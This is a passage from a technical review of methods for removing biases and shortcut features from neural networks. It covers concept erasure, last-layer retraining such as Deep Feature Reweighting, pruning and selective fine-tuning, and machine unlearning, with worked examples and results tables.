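The averages are (1, 0) for group A and (−1, 0) for group B, so d is (2, 0). The two entries are uncorrelated, so s(x) is half the first entry, and LEACE sets the first entry to zero. Both groups now average (0, 0). But the absolute value of the second entry is still 2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, so it separates the groups perfectly. A network with one small hidden layer could learn this rule.

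Even a single threshold predicts a person's group better than guessing. Assigning everyone with a second entry above 1 to group A and everyone else to group B is right for half of group A and all of group B, or 75% of people. This does not contradict the theorem, because counting mistakes is not a convex loss.

The last layer can also bring the attribute back. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that a linear classifier with two possible answers can't reveal an erased attribute, provided no linear threshold guesses the attribute better than a constant. The example above fails this condition, which is stricter than equal averages. With more than two answers, the protection can fail completely. Suppose the last layer computes three scores from the second entry, x₂:

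x₂ − 1, 0 and −x₂ − 1

It gives the first answer for (0, 2), the second for (0, 0) and the third for (0, −2), so anyone who sees the answer knows the group.

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer of a deep network in turn, to stop later layers from recovering the attribute. Applying it only before the last layer is simpler but achieves less. The erasure and the last layer are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a last layer with different weights.

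### Hiding an attribute from nonlinear predictors

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tries to remove all statistical dependence between embeddings and an attribute. The paper measures this dependence with HSIC, which is high when pairs of examples with similar embeddings also tend to share the attribute. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent. In the example above, it would still detect the difference in the second entry.

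Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to transform the embeddings. The training penalises dependence on the attribute and rewards dependence on the original embedding and, if labels are available, on the task's correct answer. They repeat this until several nonlinear classifiers guess the attribute little better than they would by always naming the most common group.

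Obliviator was tested on language-model embeddings of short biographies and tweets. For the biographies, the attribute to remove was gender and the task was to predict which of 28 professions the person had. For the tweets, the attribute was race. In the main comparisons, a classifier could still guess the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best earlier methods were applied. Obliviator brought the classifier close to chance, but usually reduced accuracy on the task somewhat.

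Much of that cost may have come from the method. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress each embedding and a decoder to reconstruct it. The decoder also receives the attribute, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain it. Their loss is

loss = reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(compressed embedding, attribute)

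where λ controls how strongly the training penalises leakage. On the biographies, with embeddings from the language model BERT, a classifier could guess gender about 56% of the time after erasure, which is close to chance. At that level, another classifier identified the profession about 74% of the time. Obliviator managed about 61% when it could use profession labels and 56% when it could not. Embeddings from the newer model LLaMA gave about 81%, but with gender accuracy still around 63%.

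The mathematical guarantee in this work assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute. If they are entangled, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge, erasing the attribute also removes some of the other information. They often are entangled in biased datasets. When Akbari and colleagues made one dialect four times as common as the other among happy tweets, and reversed the ratio among sad ones, erasure reduced accuracy more. The skewed data that caused a bias are therefore a poor choice for erasing it. These experiments used only text, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to images.

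### When the attribute and the right answer are linked

LEACE equalises the averages over the whole population, regardless of the right answers. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, as a result, whenever the attribute is associated with the task, the embeddings either lose their linear signal for the task or still contain linear information about the attribute among people with the same right answer.

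Their medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute is the presence of a chest drain, a tube that earlier models had used as a shortcut. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube. Doctors might want exactly this score, since among patients with the same diagnosis it does not depend on the tube. But it averages 0.88 over all patients with tubes and 0.11 over the rest, and LEACE forces every linear score to have the same average in both groups. If the difference between sick and healthy lungs stays at 1, the scores of patients with tubes must fall by 0.77:

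| Average score after erasure | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.23 |

Both groups now average 0.11. But a treated patient with a collapsed lung scores 0.23, much closer to a healthy patient without a tube than to an untreated patient with the same condition.

The same problem affects perfect nonlinear erasure. If the embeddings are independent of the tube but still help with the diagnosis, they must contain some information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

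He and colleagues therefore developed a version called TC-LEACE, which removes the average differences between patients with and without tubes separately for each diagnosis. Fitting it requires labels for both the diagnosis and the tube. They tested both methods on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, and trained new classifiers on the resulting embeddings. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The figures for treated and untreated cases measure how well a linear classifier separates those cases from X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

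| What the classifier detects | Original embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Treated cases | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated cases | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The original classifier was better at finding treated cases, as expected if it used the tube as a shortcut. LEACE reversed this gap and tripled its size. TC-LEACE roughly halved the original gap, but only because the AUC for treated cases fell further than the AUC for untreated ones. Neither method helped the untreated patients, whom the shortcut had put at a disadvantage. A nonlinear classifier could still detect the tube after either method.

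This part of the study covers one attribute at one hospital, and each test set contained only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. The proof doesn't depend on those numbers, and the researchers also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA with four image networks. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among people with the same task label, with an average AUC between 0.86 and 0.90. TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only when the two attributes were strongly associated. Over all 85 pairs, its benefit was not statistically significant in the planned test.

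### Equal treatment is not equal accuracy

He and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy, where the goal can be to hide an attribute. A developer repairing a biased classifier usually cares more about its errors.

Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group are ill, and 10 of 100 in another. A classifier whose output is independent of group must label equally many people ill in both, for example 25 in each. Even with the best possible selection, it misses 15 of the 40 ill people in the first group and wrongly labels 15 of the 90 healthy people in the second as ill. A perfect classifier would label 40 people ill in the first group and 10 in the second, so its output would be correlated with group.

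The conflict disappears if the attribute and the right answer are independent, as they are in the Waterbirds test set. A developer could therefore fit the erasure on a balanced sample, with each background equally common behind each kind of bird. In an experiment on sentiment in tweets, Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced both the gap between groups in how often the classifier gave each answer and a measure based on correct answers by group. The same result is not certain elsewhere, and Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". Erasing gender also won't teach a network to recognise blond men if it has seen too few of them.

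### Suppressing a cue while the network runs

A developer who knows that a network responds to a particular artefact, such as a hospital token, can try to suppress only that response. This is the idea behind a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The developer finds the artefact's direction v from pictures with and without it, much as for a concept activation vector. One version, P-ClArC, then changes the network's responses h to every new picture:

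h′ = h − (v · h − n) × v

Here v has length 1, and n is a neutral value, such as the average strength of v in pictures without the artefact. If v is (0.6, 0.8), h is (3, 4) and n is 1, the artefact's strength v · h is 5. The method subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.6, 0.8), which has the neutral strength of 1. Another version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to the responses during fine-tuning, so that the network learns not to rely on it. P-ClArC may also weaken useful features whose directions overlap with the artefact's.

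Vitry and colleagues adapted P-ClArC to remove the suspicious concepts that their search finds by following a network's corrections, so no one has to name the artefact first. For each new picture, their program subtracts these concepts from the embedding and rescales the result to the embedding's original length. They compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Original network | Suspicious concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
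|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Overall | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | Overall | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the search found concepts that mattered. Removing about four of them raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, while random removal lowered it slightly. The CelebA result is much less certain, because the figure for random removal has a margin of ±17.9 points. The gain there could be due to chance, or removing almost any concepts could have produced it. Results on a third dataset, of coloured digits, were mixed.

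Even on Waterbirds, the corrected network misclassified more than a third of the worst group, and retraining the last layer usually does better. Suppression is therefore most useful when a developer can't change the weights but can modify the embedding before it reaches the last layer.

### Removing whole units

A developer can permanently remove the units that contribute most to a bias, instead of changing the responses to each picture. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called BISE. It gives each unit a number that starts at zero. Training changes these numbers but not the original weights, and BISE keeps only the units whose numbers are zero or higher.

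The aims of the training are to classify pictures correctly, with extra weight on those that go against the bias, and to make it harder for a second classifier to read the biased attribute from the embedding. The researchers then measured accuracy on test pictures without the spurious correlation. In some experiments, they also trained the remaining weights further.

| Dataset | Training pictures that fit the bias | Original network | Units removed | Units removed, then more training |
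|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with added distortions | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with added distortions | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |

The first three rows show that an ordinary biased network can contain a smaller, less biased one. Removing units at random or by the size of their weights did not improve on the original network. But BISE works only if a suitable smaller network exists, and in the last row it apparently did not find one reliably. Its results there varied widely between runs, and only further training gave a clear improvement.

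In a separate experiment with BISE on the digits, giving unusual pictures extra weight raised accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0%. Making the attribute harder to read as well raised it only to 96.1%, although this removed slightly more of the network. BISE may therefore work mainly because it trains on reweighted data, not because it finds the units that store the bias.

BISE also needs more than "no retraining" might suggest. It uses the original training data, normally with labels for the biased attribute. With the settings in the paper, learning which units to keep takes about 100 passes through those data, not counting the training of the second classifier. For the digits, the researchers also used an unbiased validation set to choose the best version. Without it, the accuracies were 95.7% and 88.3% instead of 96.1% and 90.8%. The validation set made a larger difference in a test on toxic comments.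 Removing units from a language model raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4% with a validation set, but only to 67.9% without one.

If the attribute labels are missing, BISE can use guessed labels instead. The researchers trained another network on CelebA for just one pass and used its predictions as the bias labels. This assumes that networks learn biased cues first, which is not always true. Removing units using these labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5%.

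### Changing some weights more than others

Removing a unit also removes whatever useful information it carries. SWiFT, a method from Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, instead fine-tunes the network while changing some weights more than others. For each weight, it estimates two kinds of importance: how strongly a small change would affect the difference in error rates between groups, and how strongly it would affect the diagnosis. It then multiplies the usual training step by

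M = tanh(importance for bias ÷ importance for prediction)

after scaling both kinds of importance within each layer. The tanh function keeps M below 1. A weight with importance 0.8 for bias and 0.2 for prediction gets an M of almost 1, so it changes at nearly full speed. If the two numbers are reversed, M is about 0.24 and the weight changes only a quarter as fast.

SWiFT first adjusts the earlier layers in this way. It then sets every last-layer weight with above-average M to zero and retrains that layer. Yan and colleagues tested SWiFT on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They used about 3,600 new images labelled by skin tone and balanced between lighter and darker skin, while the original training set had 45,489 images. They then tested the network on Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection from a different source.

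| Method | AUC | Difference in error rates by skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.586 | 0.159 |
| Fine-tuning on the balanced images | 0.586 | 0.160 |
| The same, with a penalty for unequal errors | 0.587 | 0.123 |
| Removing weights linked to bias (FairPrune) | 0.560 | 0.120 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparisons because they use the same images as SWiFT. Balanced data alone didn't help here, and adding a penalty reduced the difference in errors without improving the diagnosis. SWiFT improved both, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the selective updates from that of resetting the last layer.

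On a second skin collection, SWiFT reduced the difference in errors from 0.113 to 0.064 and raised the AUC from 0.601 to 0.625. When applied to gender instead, it barely changed the AUC on one collection and raised it by about 0.01 on another. These are real improvements, but a network can treat groups more equally and still perform poorly for all of them, and an AUC of 0.668 is still too low for a dependable diagnosis.

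### When another shortcut takes over

All these methods target biases that the developer knows about or a search has found. Real data usually contain several biases. As *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) recounts, Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can strengthen its reliance on another. They called this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

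A simple score shows how this can happen. Suppose a network gives a weight of 1 to the bird's features, 2 to the background, and 1 to whether there is a boat. Each cue counts as +1 if it points to "waterbird" and −1 if it points to "landbird". A waterbird on water without a boat scores 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so the network classifies it correctly. If the developer deletes the background cue, the score falls to 1 − 1 = 0, which favors neither class.

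Further training might not remove the bias, because it can improve the score by giving more weight to either the bird or the boat. If boats appear with most of the waterbirds in the training data, and the network recognises boats more easily than birds, the boat may gain more weight.

De Moura Matos and colleagues observed something similar when they tested BISE on digits whose left and right backgrounds had different colours, both correlated with the digit. Before they removed any units, the network relied mainly on the left colour:

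| Which colours fit the digit? | Original network | Units removed | Units removed, then more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Left only | 97.2% | 88.8% | 97.5% |
| Right only | 30.3% | 44.5% | 71.1% |
| Neither | 5.2% | 7.7% | 13.7% |

Removing units made the network more accurate when only the right colour matched the digit, but less accurate when only the left one did. This would be expected if the network now relied less on the left colour and more on the right. Further training recovered the lost accuracy, but the network was still wrong on 86% of the digits that matched neither colour. The average accuracy over the four groups, which rose from 58.2% to 70.6%, obscures this high error rate.

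A developer who tests only for the original bias would miss such a change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise criticizes common tests for checking whether a model avoids a known shortcut but not whether it now uses relevant features. Repeating the whole audit after a repair, including the search for unknown weaknesses, is therefore safer than repeating only the test that exposed the original bias.

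### Are some learned biases permanent?

Zewe (2022) makes a much stronger claim in *Injecting fairness into machine-learning models*, an article from MIT's news office. It is that a certain type of network trained on unbalanced data learns a bias that is "impossible to fix" later, even by retraining on balanced data. The article describes research on deep metric learning by Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*

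A metric-learning network learns to give similar pictures nearby embeddings and different pictures distant ones, rather than to assign labels. This is useful for recognising people who were not in the training data. The embeddings are biased if, for example, those of different people with darker skin are closer together than those of different people with lighter skin. A system that treats nearby faces as the same person would then confuse darker-skinned people more often.

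The researchers tested face recognition and bird species classification. Performance gaps of at least 20 percent remained even when they used balanced data for the later task. The later classifiers included logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines, which take a network's embeddings as inputs without changing the network.

The experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that training a later classifier on balanced data may not repair biased embeddings. They don't rule out repairing the embeddings by changing the network itself. In other kinds of image network, Wang and Russakovsky greatly reduced a bias by fine-tuning every layer on suitable data, and Salman and colleagues removed a bias they had deliberately introduced. Those experiments did not use metric learning, so they don't disprove the MIT result, but they are a good reason not to apply the MIT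 result to neural networks in general.

Dullerud and colleagues' remedy, PARADE, is applied during the original training. It learns one set of distances for the intended task and another for the sensitive attribute, and discourages correlation between the two. The developer can choose how strongly to separate the two sets, and discards the second after training. PARADE reduced the gaps in both the embeddings and the later tasks, but to use it, a company with a finished network would have to train the network again.

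Without such retraining, a later classifier can help only if the people it must distinguish still have different embeddings. If two people's embeddings are close but not identical, a new last layer may still separate them, given enough labelled examples.

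## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may still have learned what the birds look like. If so, the bias lies mainly in how the last layer weighs the features, and a developer can correct it without changing the millions of weights in the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this idea with a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

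### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

The developer starts with a network trained in the ordinary way on the biased data and discards its last layer. The remaining steps are:

1. Run held-out pictures, which the network did not see in training, through the remaining layers and store the embeddings.
2. Keep every picture from the smallest group, and choose the same number at random from each of the other groups.
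3. Rescale each entry of the embeddings to the same average and spread, and fit a new last layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random choices, and average the weights.

The fit minimises

loss = average loss on the balanced pictures + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀₄₈|)

The second term, called an L1 penalty, sets a weight to exactly zero unless the feature improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. On Waterbirds the balanced sample has only about 500 pictures for 2,048 weights, so an unpenalised layer could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging several fits also helps. On CelebA a single fit reached 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

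A small calculation shows why the groups must be balanced. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the score for the right answer, and the background adds 1.5 if it matches the bird and subtracts 1.5 if it doesn't. With the usual loss for two classes, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the average loss is:

| Backgrounds that match the bird | Bird only | Bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.127 | 0.052 |
| 50% | 0.127 | 0.252 |

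Using the background more than halves the loss on the skewed data but doubles it on the balanced data. Whatever the size of its effect, the background raises the loss on a picture it contradicts by more than it lowers the loss on one it matches, because the loss is convex.

### What biased networks learn

To find out whether biased networks recognise birds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

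| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background gone, all four networks did about equally well. A network's score for a picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processes the two almost independently and combines them in the last layer, which is ideal for DFR.

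In the main experiments, which used slightly different training settings, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four percentage points on both, because the shortcuts help on data with the original skew. The method also improved much worse networks, raising one from 24.1% to 88.0% in its worst group.

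However, Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it looks about what biased training teaches. The networks had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. This table shows worst-group accuracy after DFR, depending on how the feature layers were trained:

| Training of the feature layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
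| The biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Most of the useful bird features evidently came from ImageNet, and 4,795 pictures were too few to learn them from scratch. CelebA supports the original claim better, because a network trained only on a skewed set of celebrity faces still learned enough about hair to reach 85.0%.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

The same researchers applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to sort pictures into nine broad classes. When they fitted the new last layer on ordinary pictures, the network correctly classified 92% of objects shown against black but only 86% of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. After they added pictures with random backgrounds to the fitting data, the share of test pictures whose classification did not change with the background rose from 87.5% to 93.1%.

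Reliance on texture was harder to correct. When an object's shape suggests one class and its surface another, networks trained on ImageNet usually follow the surface. The original network followed the shape in 21.4% of such cases. Fitting a new last layer on a version of ImageNet repainted to remove the original textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. A whole network trained on the repainted pictures followed the shape in 81.4% of cases, so retraining the last layer alone achieved about a fifth of the increase that training a whole network did.

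### When the features are missing

A new last layer can only use what the embedding contains. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit with images made of two small pictures, one above the other. The upper picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower showed the item to classify, such as a coat or a dress. They used a small network without pretraining.

When the digit always matched the answer, the network ignored the lower picture and scored zero in its worst group. A new last layer could then tell coats from dresses, but it did poorly on cars and trucks. There it did about as well as a last layer fitted to the features of a network that had learned only the digits, which scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The success with clothes is less impressive because the digit network's features were enough to reach 92.1% on that task. When the digit matched the answer in only 99%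 of the training pictures, the network did learn about cars and trucks, and DFR came close to the best possible accuracy.

The danger is therefore greatest when a shortcut almost never fails and the right feature is much harder to learn. DFR can also fail partially. In a test with coloured digits where the colour always matched the answer, it raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 77.3%, but a network trained without the shortcut reached 94.5%.

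A network can still learn the features needed for a group that is absent from its original training data. The researchers trained the feature layers on CelebA without any blond men, included blond men only when fitting the last layer, and got 89.0%. When they used the same blond men at both stages, they got 80.7%. A network can partly memorise its training pictures, which makes their embeddings differ from those of new pictures. A last layer fitted to the training embeddings may then work less well on new faces, so DFR uses held-out data.

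A blond man is a new combination of blond hair and male faces, both of which already appear in the training data. But if a dataset contains no examples of a particular disease or household object, the network may never learn the features that distinguish it, and reweighting the existing features won't supply them.

### A test on skin images

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* applied DFR to the skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The researchers fitted the new last layer on 240 images, 60 from each group.

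| Group | Original network | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper reports that accuracy in the group that was originally worst rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But benign lesions without patches are now the worst group, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%. The network misses far fewer cancers but raises false alarms for 22% of patients with benign lesions and no patch, up from 6%.

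Part of this change may have little to do with patches. Only 12% of the original training images were malignant, compared with half of those used for the new layer. Training the new layer on balanced images makes the network more likely to classify a lesion as malignant, so it would catch more cancers and raise more false alarms even if it were no better at telling lesions apart. AUC would help separate this shift from any real improvement in telling lesions apart, but the researchers reported only accuracy.

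The high scores in both groups with patches are also suspicious. The benign images showed real patches, but the researchers had pasted patches onto the malignant ones. The new last layer may have learned a new shortcut, which is to distinguish real patches from pasted ones.

The researchers also examined individual units. DFR gave zero weight to some units that responded to the patch and kept some that responded only to the lesion. But it also kept units that responded to the lesion when an image had no patch and to the patch instead when it had one.

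A linear layer can sometimes correct for such mixed units. If one unit responds to "lesion plus patch" and another to "patch", subtracting the patch unit from the mixed one leaves the lesion. This works only if the embedding contains a separate signal for the patch, and the L1 penalty discourages the subtraction because it needs two weights instead of one. The examples therefore show how a bias could survive, but not how much the final diagnoses depended on it.

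### Using fewer group labels

DFR requires group labels for the held-out pictures, so the developer must already know about the bias. Labelling can also be slow when a group is rare. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set, so a developer would have to look through about 12,000 faces from a similar dataset to find 100 blond men.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method from 2023, estimates which pictures matter from the original network's mistakes. It fits the last layer on held-out pictures and gives each one a weight proportional to

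e^(−γp) ÷ (number of held-out pictures in its class)

where p is the probability the original network gave to the right answer. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.10 counts about 30 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.95. Pictures with a low p often come from small groups, because that is where the shortcut fails. AFR still needs some group labels to choose γ.

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement too in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. Their method, EVaLS, retrains the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss pictures from each class. To choose how many pictures to use, it automatically divides other held-out pictures into sets that differ in how the network's predictions relate to the right answers. It then keeps the version of the last layer with the highest accuracy on its worst set.

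*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, also changes the feature layers. It divides the training pictures into two halves by how much more each picture's embedding resembles the average for its own class than the average for the other class, then trains the network to do equally well on both halves. Finally, it fits a DFR layer to several saved versions of the network and keeps the best combination.

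| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Fitting and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| ProME | Fitting and choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% |

EVaLS's result on CelebA is more convincing than its result on Waterbirds. EVaLS retrains on the validation set, and in Waterbirds that set already shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. The method therefore benefits from balancing done by the dataset's creators, even though it uses no group labels itself. CelebA doesn't provide this help, because its validation set has the same skew as its training set.

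ProME's small advantage over DFR suggests that changing the feature layers adds little on these two image datasets, although the figures come from separate papers with different procedures. Its advantage was larger on a collection of toxic comments, 78.7% against 70.1%. Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of training the feature layers on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 69.0% with one and 78.9% with the other before they fitted a new last layer. Afterwards, both were between 90% and 91%, so the bias in a network's answers is a poor guide to how well the network can be repaired.

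### Why balance matters more than retraining

Some earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data seemed as skewed as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that ordinary training bunches each class's embeddings around an average dominated by the large groups, and that retraining on held-out data corrects the effect. But they found no strong sign of such bunching within the usual training time.

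They then varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones, separately in the training data and the held-out data. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary networks on the held-out pictures. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it worsened results for the worst group when the held-out data were less balanced.

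Methods that don't explicitly require balanced groups still balance them indirectly. AFR does this by giving more weight to pictures the network gets wrong. Even balancing the classes helps a little. Making blond and dark-haired people each half of a CelebA sample raises the share of blond men from 0.85% to about 3%. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit on how well methods that retrain the last layer without group labels can perform.

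That limit assumes the labels cover every important shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two shortcuts, the style of an added picture and its colour, and gave DFR labels only for style. When colour matched the answer in 95% of the training pictures, DFR's worst-group accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower than with labels for both. EVaLS, which used no labels for either shortcut, did better than DFR with style labels alone. A developer who suspects further biases may therefore do better by giving extra weight to the network's mistakes than by balancing only the labelled groups.

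### Why the bias survived in other experiments

These successes seem to conflict with the bias-transfer experiments. Salman and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on balanced faces, and the network still associated men with old age. The doubt about whether those faces were truly balanced does not resolve the conflict, because the bias also remained in a test, reported in the appendix, with equal numbers of men and women in each age class.

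Wang and Russakovsky cite the amount of data as an explanation, noting that Kirichenko and colleagues had 130,216 CelebA pictures. But only the feature layers need a dataset that large, not the last layer. The comparison below suggests other explanations.

| | DFR on Waterbirds | Age experiment on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | ImageNet, then 4,795 birds | 10,000 faces |
| Strength of the shortcut | 95% | 80% |
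| Pictures for the new last layer | About 500 | 10,000 |
| Cue in the new pictures | Both backgrounds, equally often | Both genders, equally often |
| Fitting | L1 penalty, average of ten fits | 20 passes of ordinary training |
| Measure of success | Worst-group accuracy | Sensitivity to gender, compared with a network from unbiased data |

The age experiment's weaker shortcut and 20 times as many pictures for retraining the last layer should have made the repair easier. But its feature layers had learned from far fewer pictures, and may not have separated signs of age from signs of gender. If the embedding mixes the two and has no separate signal for gender, no choice of last-layer weights can undo the mixture. This would also explain why a yellow square spread evenly over all classes still affected the network when only the last layer was retrained, but not when every layer was.

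Too little training may also have contributed. With 1,024 pictures in each batch, 20 passes through 10,000 faces give only about 200 updates, which may have left the last layer well short of the best one for those features.

The two groups of researchers also asked different questions. A network can become much more accurate on its worst group and still be more sensitive to gender than one that never learned the shortcut. The skin and texture results show that DFR, too, can leave part of a bias in place.

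Several of the other bias-transfer tests are weak evidence against DFR because their new data did not contain the old cue. For the age network, the most direct check would be to fit its last layer with DFR's penalty and averaging. If the link between gender and age remained, the problem would be in the features.

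## Can a network be made to forget the biased examples?

If a bias has reached the features, a developer has to change the earlier layers as well as the last one. One approach is to identify the training pictures behind the bias and then use machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen them. Researchers developed machine unlearning mainly for privacy, because laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people ask companies to erase their data, and a network may have memorised some of it.

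### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different networks. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning in terms of probabilities. Unlearning an example is exact if each possible network is as likely to result as it would have been if the developer had trained without the example from the start. The simplest way to achieve this is to delete the example and train again from scratch.

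Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to reduce an example's influence without removing it completely. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) also distinguishes between reducing an example's influence and removing it completely. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step by changing the weights to raise the loss on the pictures to forget. Many methods combine this with ordinary training on the remaining pictures to protect accuracy.

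Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning with a method called SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer randomly splits the training data into separate shards, trains one network on each, and combines the networks' predictions for each new picture by vote. Deleting a picture then requires retraining only the network trained on it. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each addition, so retraining can resume from the last save before the deleted picture was added. On average, slicing saves at most a third of the retraining computation for a single deletion.

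The savings shrink quickly as deletions accumulate. With ten shards, a random deletion misses any given shard with probability 0.9, and K scattered deletions all miss it with probability 0.9ᴷ. The developer therefore has to retrain on about this share of the data:

| Scattered deletions | 1 − 0.9ᴷ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.997% |

With 100 deletions, the chance that at least one of the ten networks needs no retraining is about 0.03%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletions as shards.

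SISA can also reduce accuracy, because each network sees less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning eight records from a simple shopping dataset was 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, unlearning 39 images was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures with the right answer among the top five guesses fell by 19 points. Starting every network from a pretrained model greatly reduced such losses on another dataset. But deleting examples from the shards would not remove a bias already in the pretrained model.

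A more basic drawback of SISA is that the developer must have used it from the start, before the bias was discovered. SISA also would not prevent the bias. Ten random shards of Waterbirds would each contain five or six waterbirds on land and roughly the original 95% correlation, so all ten networks would probably learn the shortcut and vote the same way. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the method to delete a whole class, but a developer with a biased bird classifier wants to keep both classes.

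### A correlation has no list of bad examples

Unlearning needs a list of examples to forget. In privacy cases, the list comes from the people who ask for deletion. A spurious correlation doesn't come with a list, because it is a property of the whole dataset. A photograph of a duck on a lake is a correct and useful example of a duck, and deleting any one of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water would hardly weaken the correlation.

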